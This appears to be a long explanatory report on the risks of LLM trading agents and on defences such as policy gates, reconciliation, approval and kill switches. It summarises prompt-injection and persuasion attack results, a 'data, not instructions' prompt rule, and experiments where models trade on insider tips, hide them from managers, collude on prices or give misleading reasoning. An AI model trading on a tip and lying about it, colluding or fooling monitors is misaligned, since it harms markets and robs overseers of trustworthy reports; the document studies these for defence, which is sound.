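Corroboration means that the agent acts on a report only after a second source confirms it. Its value depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose each of two outlets publishes a false report about XYZ 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 0.01 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). If the second outlet copies the first half the time, both are wrong about 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 50 times as often.

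News outlets often copy one another, so ten articles may all rest on one agency report. A program can catch some of this by looking for shared wording or a common credited source. Counting social media posts does not confirm a story and can make a false one look credible, because one person can control many accounts. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published agent designs and found none that both recorded where its news came from and required a second source.

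Adding more models is a weaker form of corroboration because they usually read the same feed, but how they are arranged still matters. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three kinds of team on eight stocks. False information changed 75 per cent of the single agent's decisions. It changed only 9 per cent when three analysts reported separately to an aggregator, which passed a summary to the trader. When the analysts debated first, it changed 74 per cent, because the debate turned the false claim into an apparent consensus.

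The false claim still appeared in the analysts' text in every run. The aggregator did not remove it but wrote a more cautious summary, and the trader then declined to act. Without an attack, the team traded as often as the single agent, but that was for only one stock in eight, so the test can't show how many good trades such a system would miss.

### The cost of waiting

While an agent waits for confirmation, the price can move. Suppose the agent could sell its 40 shares of XYZ at $48 as soon as the report appears. If the report is true, the price falls to $44 before a second source confirms it, and waiting costs 40 × $4 = $160. If the report is false, the price returns to $50, and an agent that sold immediately must pay 40 × $2 = $80 more than it received to buy the shares back.

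If *p* is the probability that the report is true, waiting is cheaper on average when

160 × *p* < 80 × (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is below one third. At these prices, an agent should wait for confirmation of an anonymous post, but not of a report from an outlet that is nearly always right. The calculation assumes that the agent knows *p*, and a hacked news account defeats it because the source looks reliable. It also leaves out the risk of a much larger loss if many agents sell together.

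Many agents would probably lose little by waiting. Wang and Saxena estimate that the advantage from a news report disappears within seconds to minutes. They also found that TradingAgents, a widely used open-source design, took more than four minutes to make a decision. The market fell in less time than that after the AP hoax in 2013, so an agent that slow would have sold after the fall.

It is also unclear how much agents gain from news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested agents with their normal headlines and with headlines about other companies. The wrong headlines lowered total return by 2.2 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 1.1, so they may have had no effect. Removing the news did not make the agents' decisions worse. Yet the agents gave news as the reason for 29 per cent of their decisions. If the right news adds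 so little, a ten-minute delay in reading it can't lower returns much.

A developer can also limit how much the agent changes a position in response to an unconfirmed report, an approach that Wang and Saxena propose but did not test. The agent might sell 10 of its 40 XYZ shares on the first report and the other 30 after an official filing. If the report is false, buying back the 10 shares costs $20, compared with $80 for all 40. The program, not the model, has to decide whether a report counts as confirmed, because a model that has accepted a false story may also describe it as confirmed.

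### Separating data from instructions

The simplest defence against indirect prompt injection is to tell the model in its prompt not to follow instructions found in outside text. The prompt printed in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), for example, includes a statement that the headlines "are data, not instructions". Such a statement is easy to add, but the model still receives the headlines and the instructions as one stream of text, and nothing forces it to treat them differently.

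Warning labels on false news may not protect every model. Wang and Saxena tested models with false items marked as adversarial and with the same items presented as ordinary headlines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision 46 per cent of the time when the items were unmarked and never when they were marked. GPT-4.1-mini changed its decision 70 per cent of the time in both versions. The marked items also appeared in a different place in the prompt, so the label may not account for all of Claude's improvement. A developer would need to test labels on the model in use, and in practice nobody knows in advance which headlines to mark.

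A stronger defence is to use separate models for reading the news and for trading. The reading model has no access to the order tool, and its output has to fit a schema with fields such as the company, the type of event and the date. The trading model sees only those fields, and there is no field for a hidden instruction to buy a stock. This doesn't protect against false news, because a false event also fits the schema.

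The gate also limits what an injected instruction can achieve. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a test with 36 attempts to make an agent carry out an unauthorised action. An agent with direct access to trading accepted all 36, and one with the rules written in its prompt accepted 20. When the agent could only propose an action and separate code checked the authorisation, all 36 attempts failed and all eight legitimate requests went through. Ren, Zhang and colleagues present the test as a demonstration of the mechanism, not as a measure of safety in live use. The check would also not stop an attack that leads the agent to place an order it is allowed to place.

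### Recomputing the figures

False numbers are easier to catch than false reports of events, because a program can often calculate the right number. The code that checks the customer's 2 per cent rule can also calculate moving averages and other trading indicators from the broker's price history.

It is better to keep out false indicators with code than to rely on the model to notice a contradiction. Wang and Saxena gave models false indicators alongside the correct ones. GPT-4o ignored the false set every time, but the newer GPT-5 changed its decision in 60 per cent of those tests. A program that accepts only the indicators it calculates itself avoids this conflict.

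Recalculating can't catch an error in the inputs, as with the order based on the old $10 price. In the TradeTrap price test, comparing the feed with a second one would have shown Microsoft at $200 in one and above $500 in the other. The program should stop trading a stock when two feeds differ by more than a small margin, such as 1 per cent. It should not average them, because the average of $200 and $520, for example, is $360, which is also wrong.

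### Reconciling positions with the broker

The broker's books show what the account actually owns. Trading firms compare their own books with the broker's every day, as Ren and colleagues note. For each stock, the calculation is

difference = shares in the agent's record − shares in the broker's record.

Suppose the agent's record shows no XYZ shares and the broker's shows 20. An agent told to hold $1,000 of XYZ would then buy the position a second time. The program should stop the order, replace the agent's figure with the broker's, and report the error to the customer.

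Comparing the agent's holdings with the broker's records once a day is too slow for an agent that can trade every ten minutes. In the TradeTrap holdings test, the error repeated at every decision, so the account could be far from its intended position by the evening. The check should run before each order and use its own connection to the broker. The researchers tampered with the interface the agent used to read its positions, so a check that used the same interface would have read the same false data and missed the error.

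Some differences have harmless causes. If an order for 20 shares has filled only 12 so far, the agent may have recorded all 20. After a one-for-five reverse split, an old record of 100 shares should become 20. The program can identify these causes by checking open orders and company announcements, but it should hold back new orders in the affected stock until it has done so.

In TradeTrap, the true trading record stayed correct, so comparing the agent's records with it would have exposed the false holdings as soon as they appeared. This is an inference from the set-up, because Yan and colleagues did not test the defence. Ren and colleagues found no study that had compared an agent's records with a broker's while deliberately introducing errors.

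Reconciliation does not work for the rest of an agent's memory, because no broker's record can confirm or correct a note such as "XYZ is under investigation". Wang and Saxena recommend storing doubtful notes separately until a check confirms them. Each note should also carry its source and date, so that the program can delete it if the publisher withdraws the story.

Deleting the note does not undo its effects. The agent may already have sold XYZ, recorded the sale as a success, and drawn a general lesson about companies under investigation. To find these effects, the program has to log which notes the model read before each decision and which new notes followed. According to Ren and colleagues, tracing every later decision that one corrupted input affected is an open problem.

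## Insider trading, manipulation and collusion by agents

Suppose a customer lets an agent read their email as well as trade. A friend who works at XYZ writes that another company will announce tomorrow that it is buying XYZ for $65 a share. The agent buys 20 shares of XYZ at $50 and gains $300 the next day. The order fits the schema, stays within every limit and is based on true information, so it would pass all the checks described so far. But it is probably illegal, because the email contained material nonpublic information, meaning news that would move the price and isn't public yet.

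Other orders can look ordinary on their own but break the law in combination. In spoofing, a trader places large orders that they plan to cancel, so that other traders see false demand and move the price. In a wash trade, the same trader is both buyer and seller, which makes a stock look more heavily traded than it is. Many of these offences depend on intent, which is hard to establish when no person chose the order.

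### The 2023 insider-trading experiment

The best-known test of this kind is *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. GPT-4 played an automated trader at an invented firm. Its manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. GPT-4 searched for safer trades without success, and a colleague predicted a falling market. Another employee then told it about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management did not approve of insider trading, and the prompt did not tell it to lie.

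GPT-4 traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from Amy, according to the summary by Ren and colleagues. The experimenters also varied the instructions, from ones that encouraged profit to ones that strongly discouraged illegal trades. This changed the rate of insider trading substantially, and the strictest instruction brought it close to zero but did not eliminate it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment matters mainly for its design, which other researchers have reused.

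### How newer models respond to a tip

In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy (2024) report that they tried to reproduce this result, but their early attempts to get a model to make the insider trade failed. They later got models to break financial rules in a scenario about misusing customers' money, but did not test whether the models would hide it. They suspect that most models treat breaking the law as one more cost to weigh against profit.

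*Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* describes a similar test of seven models, most of them from 2025, with 300 trials for each version of the prompt. The GPT and Claude models refused to trade on the tip. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B often traded on it, at rates that depended heavily on superficial details such as names and formatting. Testing one of these four models with a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a slightly different one.

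In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the Alpha scenario on seven open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A single agent traded on the tip in 35.4 per cent of 14,000 runs. Three agents working as a team to gather information, recommend a trade and make the decision did so in 68.2 per cent. In both set-ups, about 91 per cent of these trades came with a report that hid the tip. When the manager then asked directly, the agent nearly always stuck to the false account.

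A single agent traded on the tip in 22 per cent of runs when the prompt made detection likely and in 45 per cent when it made detection unlikely. Under what the researchers call existential pressure, a single agent told to act ethically traded on the tip in 10 per cent of runs, and a team told the same did so in 91 per cent. Part of that gap may arise because the researchers had the team's first agent pass on both public and private market signals, so the other two received the tip as ordinary input.

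Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading. The share of all runs in which an agent traded on the tip and kept up the deception fell from 31 to 6 per cent for single agents and from 62 to 15 per cent for teams.

These tests suggest that some developers, but not all, have largely trained this behaviour out of their models in simple scenarios. So a broker that lets customers connect any model can't rely on the model to refuse.

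### Whether the scenario is too contrived

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the 2023 prompt supplied the role, the goal and the opportunity. GPT-4 may have continued a story about a dishonest trader without forming a deceptive aim of its own.

Shkolnikov tested this with two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. After the insider trade, Shkolnikov asked each model whether nonpublic information had reached Alpha and measured how strongly it favoured a false answer. When the manager did not already know about the tip, this preference was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, so it depended partly on whether the answer could mislead her. But the effect almost vanished for some phrasings of the question. Telling the models to hide the source raised concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24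 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a goal and a reason to hide it, so they were far from working out the whole strategy by themselves.

The source of the aim matters less to a broker, because deployed agents also get a role and a profit goal from a prompt, and a false report misleads a compliance officer even if the model is only playing a part. Agents also misbehave outside staged tests. Anthropic (2026) cites an incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The objection is still a reason not to read the percentages as forecasts, since a model's response to a planted tip doesn't show how often real agents come across such tips.

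### Talking an agent into a violation

A model that refuses to trade on an insider tip may still give in to a persistent user. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 31 scenarios built from real regulatory cases, covering insider trading and spoofing as well as loans, payments and insurance. Each scenario has a database that the agent can change, along with permission checks and an activity log. The researchers could therefore judge an attack by what the agent did, whereas many earlier tests looked only at what it wrote.

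The researchers wrote 856 attacks on 107 weaknesses, using eight techniques for each. In some attacks, the attacker poses as an authority or presents the request as hypothetical. The table gives results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses that at least one attack exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
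| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The last column better reflects the risk from an attacker who can try again. Persuasion generally worked better than technical tricks. For eight of the ten models, asking the agent to play a role succeeded more often than disguising the request in code. Yang and colleagues also compare business areas, but those figures are doubtful because they list scenarios about an insurance-claim review and a securities adviser under credit.

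They also tested three guard models, which read requests and flag the ones that look like attacks.

| Guard model | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged legitimate requests more often than attacks. LLaMA Guard 4, the best of the three, would still be hard to use. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, it would flag about 61 of them and about 2,960 legitimate requests, so only about one in 50 flagged requests would be an attack.

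### Manipulation by an agent told only to make money

Trading programs can learn to manipulate a market without anyone asking them to. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a program learned by trial and error with profit as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning. It discovered spoofing because the simulation let it place and cancel limit orders. In another simulation, which Ren and colleagues summarise, a reinforcement learner controlled a language model's posts on a social feed. It learned to mislead a trader that followed the feed and raised its own profit by about 50 per cent.

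A language model in a trading agent has usually not spent thousands of rounds learning what is profitable in a particular market, so it may never find such strategies. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lawful tasks in a simulated market. In 1,680 sessions, the only suspicious pattern was an agent trading with itself. This can happen when an agent has an open order to sell XYZ at $50.10 and then offers to buy at $50.20 while no one else is selling for less.

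The agent sometimes traded with itself when it acted as a market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell, but never when its task was simply to buy. Sonnet did so in 10 of 30 sessions with no gate to reject such orders, and in 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did so in 3 of 240. The gate stopped all of these trades, although its other rules helped cut Sonnet's completed trades by about 15 per cent. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design a manipulative strategy, it refused in all 240 rounds.

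### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law mainly targets agreements between rivals, but rivals can keep prices high without agreeing to. Most experiments on this simulate a market where two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. In each round, the firms set prices at the same time, and customers tend to prefer the cheaper product.

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
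|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.70 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

At 1.47, neither firm gains by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. Both earn most at 1.92, but each is then tempted to undercut the other, as in the last row. High prices last only if each firm expects a price cut to cost it more in later rounds than it gains now. Researchers score the result as

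(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Two firms that both charge 1.70 score about 0.7.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which reuses the design, describes it as 300 rounds in which each agent saw a record of recent history and was told to maximise long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes to the prompt raised or lowered them. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, repeated the experiment with nine newer models, in markets of two and three firms. Collusion is usually harder with more firms, but all three commercial models, including GPT-5, still kept prices above the competitive level.

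These results apply most directly to online shops, where a few sellers set prices and watch one another. A stock exchange has many more traders, most of them anonymous, and any of them can offer a better price.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied a market closer to an exchange, where the traders were reinforcement learners, not language models. Several of them received information about an asset's value. Buying heavily on this information pushes up the price and reveals the information, so the group earns more if everyone trades small amounts. The programs learned to do this without communicating.

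The programs learned to keep their trades small in two ways. When there was little random trading, a large price move suggested that someone had traded heavily, and the others responded by trading heavily too, which cut everyone's profits. When there was a lot of random trading, no threat was necessary. A program that happened to lose money on a large trade stopped making large trades, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. All the programs learned this way, so they all kept their trades small without any threats or punishments that an investigator could find.

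The simulation shows that profit-seeking alone can produce this outcome. It is weak evidence about agents built on Claude or GPT, because its programs practised against a few rivals for a very long time under fixed market rules. Agents that share a model may also trade alike without coordination.

Most tests of language models in trading markets have let the models communicate with one another. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), five buyers and five sellers traded over 30 rounds, and the sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another. Mixing different models did not always reduce the collusion. According to Ren and colleagues, regulatory oversight reduced collusion in this market, while pressure from an authority figure increased it.

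In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, OpenAI's o3 read the logs of simulated auctions and scored them for illegality. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. Scores from a single model are a rough measure, but the logs also show agents openly discussing how to avoid competing. Such discussion is closer to an ordinary cartel than to silent coordination, and it requires a communication channel that agents working for competing customers would not normally share.

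### What trade surveillance can see

Exchanges and brokers look for misconduct after the fact with trade surveillance software, which searches records of orders and trades for suspicious patterns and alerts an investigator. Because the software analyzes a whole series of orders, it can detect spoofing that a check on each order on its own would miss.

Nandi and colleagues point out that a lack of alerts can be weak evidence that an agent is behaving well. If the gate blocks every order that would trade against another of the agent's orders, surveillance will never report a self-trade, however often the agent attempts one. The broker should therefore record blocked orders too.

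The same study shows how hard it is to catch manipulation without accusing honest traders. Fixed rules raised no false alarms in 500 legitimate sessions but caught only 64 of 100 sessions with randomly generated manipulative patterns. A detector trained on similar patterns caught all 100 but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker. An automated search also found manipulative strategies that the fixed rules missed completely.

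*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do market surveillance. Each model received a marked trading record with up to four records on either side and had to decide whether the marked record was part of a manipulation.

| Monitor | Manipulative records caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.9% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% | 61.6% |
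| Claude Fable | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.7% | 59.5% |
| Fixed rules | 72.2% | 79.7% |
| Trained statistical detector | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The statistical detector is a much simpler program than any of the language models, but it learned from 900 labelled examples of the same artificial kinds of manipulation used in the test, while the language models got no examples. Real markets provide far fewer confirmed cases. Manipulation is also much rarer in real markets than in the test, where half the records were manipulative, so a much smaller share of alerts would be correct.

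The language models also relied on clues that a real manipulator would not provide. When Luo and colleagues gave the accounts neutral names instead of ones that hinted at each trader's role, the models' scores fell by 8 to 18 points. Three of the four models did worst on pump-and-dump schemes, in which traders buy together to drive up the price and then sell.

Insider trading is harder to detect because a single purchase may not look unusual. Investigators can look for people who bought shortly before a takeover announcement, but a $1,000 purchase would barely stand out. Collusion between agents at different brokers does not show up in any one broker's records. Ren and colleagues note that statistical measures of coordinated trading exist, but they found no study that applied them to agents in live markets.

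### Keeping the tip away from the agent

Banks use information barriers to separate employees who know about pending deals from those who trade. The equivalent for a trading agent is to deny it access to the information. In the XYZ example, the customer could connect their email to one agent and their brokerage account to another, with no shared memory. In the team that Onyame and colleagues tested, the barrier would have to stop the first agent from passing Sally's message to the other two.

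A firm can also keep a restricted list of companies it holds confidential information about, and have the policy gate reject any order for their shares. The list should stay out of the model's prompt, because adding a company would suggest to the model that something is about to happen there. An error message that mentions the list would suggest the same thing.

None of the experiments in this section tests an information barrier. The argument for using one is that a model can't trade on a tip it never receives. But a barrier can't stop a tip that arrives through a permitted source, such as a leaked document on a public website.

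### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models generate reasoning before they act, and reading it is sometimes enough for a monitor to catch a lie, as in one run by Onyame and colleagues. Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that the trade was based on Sally's inside information and that it needed to "formulate a deceptive response". It then told Amy that market trends had prompted the purchase.

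But the reasoning may leave out what drove the decision. Lee and Park cite research in which reasoning models mentioned a planted hint less than 20 per cent of the times they used it. In their own experiment, they compared the influences each model named with those that statistically predicted its prices. The most collusive model wrote that it meant to cooperate but misdescribed what drove its prices. With three firms, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of any model and still kept prices above the competitive level, so a monitor that looked only for inaccurate reasoning would not have flagged it.

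*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a model does what its reasoning says it will, using poker, where a program can calculate a reference action for each hand. When Claude Haiku 4.5 put its decision in a labelled field, its action differed from that decision only 0.7 per cent of the time. When Wang extracted decisions from free text, the apparent mismatch rose to over 20 per cent, mostly because of extraction errors. The model was less reliable at getting from its reasoning to a decision, misapplying its own stated rule in 13.9 per cent of decisions, nearly always by being too cautious.

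An agent can pass this kind of test and still hide an insider trade. If it buys XYZ because of the email but says it did so because the industry is growing, its explanation still matches its order.

An investigator can test whether the email mattered by rerunning the decision many times with and without it. If the agent buys in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in 3 of 20 without it, the email very probably influenced the purchase, whatever explanation the agent gave. One run of each is not enough, because leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 per cent of the time in tests that Ren and colleagues review. The investigator also needs a complete record of what the model read and which version was running.

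Explanations can mislead the monitor too. In one *ReguSim* trade, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a stock had risen 15.4 per cent, beyond the market's 10 per cent daily limit, but still tried to sell and stated that its order complied with the rules. Luo and colleagues showed other models 128 orders that the simulator had rejected and asked whether each was acceptable. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. It approved 2 when it saw the explanation and was told to check the order explicitly. The effect was not clear for the other three models. Still, it is safer for a monitor to judge the order against the rules and the account before reading the explanation.

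## Human approval, monitoring and stopping an agent

When an agent proposes a trade, such as buying 20 shares of XYZ for $1,000, and approval is on, the customer sees the order on their phone and the agent doesn't place it until they answer. If approval is off, the customer gets a notification after the agent has already bought the shares.

| Form of oversight | What the person sees | How long they have | What they can still undo |
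|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every order | each order, usually with the agent's explanation | until the request expires | everything, since no order has gone out |
| Approving large or unusual orders | only the orders that a rule picks out | until the request expires | those orders, but not the ones that skipped approval |
| Alerts afterwards | a notice of each trade | no time before the trade | unfilled orders; a filled order only by trading back |
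| Stopping the agent | positions, losses and open orders | until the agent's next order | future orders, and open ones if the broker cancels them in time |

Reversing a mistaken trade can be expensive. If the agent buys 100 shares instead of 20 at $50 each, and the price falls to $49 before the customer sells the extra 80, the mistake costs $80.

### Approving each order

The price can move while the agent waits for approval. If the customer answers after 20 minutes and XYZ has risen to $52, a market order for 20 shares costs $1,040. An approval should therefore specify a limit price and expire within minutes.

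The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. For a purchase with cash, the safe default is not to trade. The owner of an account with a short position may need to buy back the shares quickly, and so should decide in advance which orders the agent can send without approval.

An approval step can let the user edit an agent's proposed action as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user confirms the proposed action. In the other, the system hands the action to the user, who can change its details before it goes ahead. For example, if the agent proposed an order for 200 shares, the user could correct the number to 20.

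### Why people approve bad orders

People pay less attention to approval requests as they receive more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked them for permission before it ran commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

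An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers rejected only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results when it made the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, whereas a customer would probably check a $50,000 purchase from their savings more carefully. The decline over a session is still a concern for anyone who approves dozens of small trades a day.

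In ordinary use, people approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of its plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a customer may think harder about a trading plan, such as "buy $100 after a 2 per cent fall, at most once a day and $500 a month", than about each purchase. The policy gate can then enforce the approved limits.

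Some approval requests don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105. In 31 of these, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking.

A customer can likewise approve an options order without seeing its effect. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require customers to approve every order from an agent, but Wang and Saxena found that both allow trades with potentially unlimited losses if the customer's account permits them. If an agent leaves out the protective put in the earlier options example, the customer sees only a routine order that brings in about $100.

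Other figures are hard to check even when the screen shows them. One is implied volatility, the size of the future price swings that an option's price implies, which must be calculated with a pricing formula. It often rises before an event such as an earnings report and falls afterwards. In another example from Wang and Saxena, an agent buys a 30-day call, with a strike equal to the share price, when implied volatility is 80 per cent. After the event, implied volatility drops to 25 per cent, and the call loses money unless the stock has risen by more than 8.7 per cent.

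For a $100 stock, ignoring interest, that contract costs about $910. If the share price doesn't move, the contract is worth about $290 after the drop in volatility. A customer can be right that the stock will rise and still lose money, and a chart of the share price doesn't show that the option is expensive. The broker could recalculate the volatility from current option prices and show what the contract would be worth if volatility fell.

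### Deference to the agent

People may also approve an order because they think the agent's judgment is better than their own. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI recommendations influence investors. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could change their choice.

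After seeing the recommendation, 81 per cent of participants revised their portfolios. Nearly all of them moved towards it, typically by about half the suggested change. Overall, about 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. If one recommendation put 60 per cent in risky products and the other 20 per cent, the two groups would end up about 15 percentage points apart. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their expected return for that risk.

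Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect, so the participants seem to have responded to the recommendation itself. They had chosen their own portfolio first, so they could compare the recommendation with it. A customer who approves an agent's order usually sees the agent's proposed amount first. Asking the customer for a maximum amount before showing the order would give them a similar reference point.

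Presenting an agent's work more clearly doesn't always help people judge it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies in which people checked records of agents' work and missed small errors with serious effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

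*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight works only if the person can see what is happening without relying on the agent. The approval screen for a trade should therefore show the broker's figures for the price, cost and largest possible loss, not the agent's.

### Asking about fewer orders

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a person to approve five actions a day with one that asks for 500 approvals. The second covers more actions, but its tired reviewer may approve a harmful one without reading it. The safest system may therefore ask for fewer approvals.

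In Anthropic's figures, a person catches 17 per cent of bad requests when requests are rare and 5 per cent after 50 requests. If the same rates held for orders, a rule that forwards only a few orders to a person would catch more bad ones than forwarding every order, provided it forwarded more than 5/17, or about 29 per cent, of the bad ones. The rates for trades may be quite different, but a fairly crude rule could still work better than asking about everything.

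Such a rule could pick out large orders, the first purchase of any stock, and trades based on unconfirmed news. The first-purchase condition would catch the mistaken order for 20 shares of XYY, which passed every limit at the policy gate. The size threshold should apply to the day's total as well as to each order.

Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Limiting approval requests per hour would help, provided the program holds back any orders beyond the limit instead of approving them.

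### A confirmation that the agent can clear

Some confirmation steps do not involve a person. The brokerage tastytrade lets agents trade through an MCP server. In the confirmation process Wang and Saxena describe, the agent first submits the order as a dry run, which tests it without sending it to the market. The server then returns a token, a code that permits the real order, and the agent has 60 seconds to use it.

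The dry run can expose a faulty order, and the token links the real order to the one the agent tested. But the same agent requests and uses the token, so the step shows only that its two calls are consistent. An agent following a hidden instruction to buy the wrong stock can test that purchase and then confirm it.

A confirmation step that exists only as an instruction in the prompt is weaker still. The open-source tool tasty-agent, which also connects to tastytrade accounts, instructs the model to ask for confirmation, but its order function runs on a single call whether or not the model has asked.

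Wang and Saxena recommend that the customer confirm orders through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as the broker's own app. The approval should be tied to a digest, a short code calculated from every field of the order. If the customer approves 20 shares and the agent then submits 200, the codes differ and the broker rejects the order. This check protects the customer only if the agent can't operate the app, for example through access to the customer's phone or browser.

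### Watching after the trade

With approval off, the customer depends on alerts. Finder reports that Robinhood sends a push notification for every trade and keeps a live feed of the agent's activity. The customer can disconnect the agent with one tap.

Notifications for every trade can become as routine as approval requests. If an agent makes 40 small purchases totaling $4,000 in a day, the last notice looks much like the first and doesn't show the total. An alert about the total, a new kind of asset or an unusual loss would be more useful.

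The *Singapore Consensus* also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often let agents act without approval, but also interrupt them more often. Those users may be replacing approval with interruption. In trading, though, an interruption may come after an order has filled.

Even an unfilled order can be hard to cancel. Robinhood tells customers in *Cancel or replace an order* to cancel orders waiting for Nasdaq's opening auction before 9:25 a.m., five minutes before the market usually opens. If trading in a stock has stopped, Robinhood may accept a request to cancel a fractional-share order, such as one for $100 of a stock at $48.50 a share, but it won't process the request until trading resumes.

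### Four minutes per decision

People are slow to react, but the agent may be slow too. Wang and Saxena timed five complete runs of TradingAgents, using the smallest model it supports and the shortest reasoning. The median run took over 240 seconds.

| Type of trading | Typical time |
|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | under 0.0001 seconds |
| Algorithmic trading | under 0.1 seconds |
| Trading within a day | about 1 second |
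| Trading over days | about 10 seconds |
| TradingAgents | over 240 seconds |

Taking four minutes to make a decision is acceptable for an agent that chooses a few stocks each week, but it is dangerous if the agent also relies on the model to detect a crash. If the price starts to fall just after the agent reads it, the agent first finishes a decision based on the old price. It then reads the new price and takes another four minutes to decide, so it may take eight minutes to react. An agent that calls one model once can be much faster.

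TradingAgents has a risk team that can overrule a trade, but that team is also made up of language models and decides by debate. An emergency stop has to be ordinary code that reads prices directly.

### What a kill switch should do

A reliable kill switch works at the policy gate or the broker, where it can reject every new order from the agent, whatever the model generates. Typing "stop trading" into the chat is less reliable because the model may not process the message until it has finished its current decision, and may misinterpret it.

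Stopping an agent may not cancel orders it has already sent to the broker, so those orders need to be handled separately. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, disabling the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel submitted orders. The agreement also lets the agent run scheduled tasks as often as once a minute. A faulty task that bought $100 of stock every minute could spend $6,000 while the user was in an hour-long meeting, if the account held enough money.

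Cancelling every open order can be unsafe. It would remove any stop-loss that protects the customer's shares. If an agent has sold one option and is still waiting to buy another to limit the possible loss, cancelling the purchase leaves the account without that protection. The kill switch should show these orders separately, with the account's largest possible loss before and after cancellation.

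The switch that stops the agent should not automatically sell all the customer's holdings, because a rushed sale can turn a temporary fall in price into a real loss. The customer needs a way to sell by hand while the agent is off.

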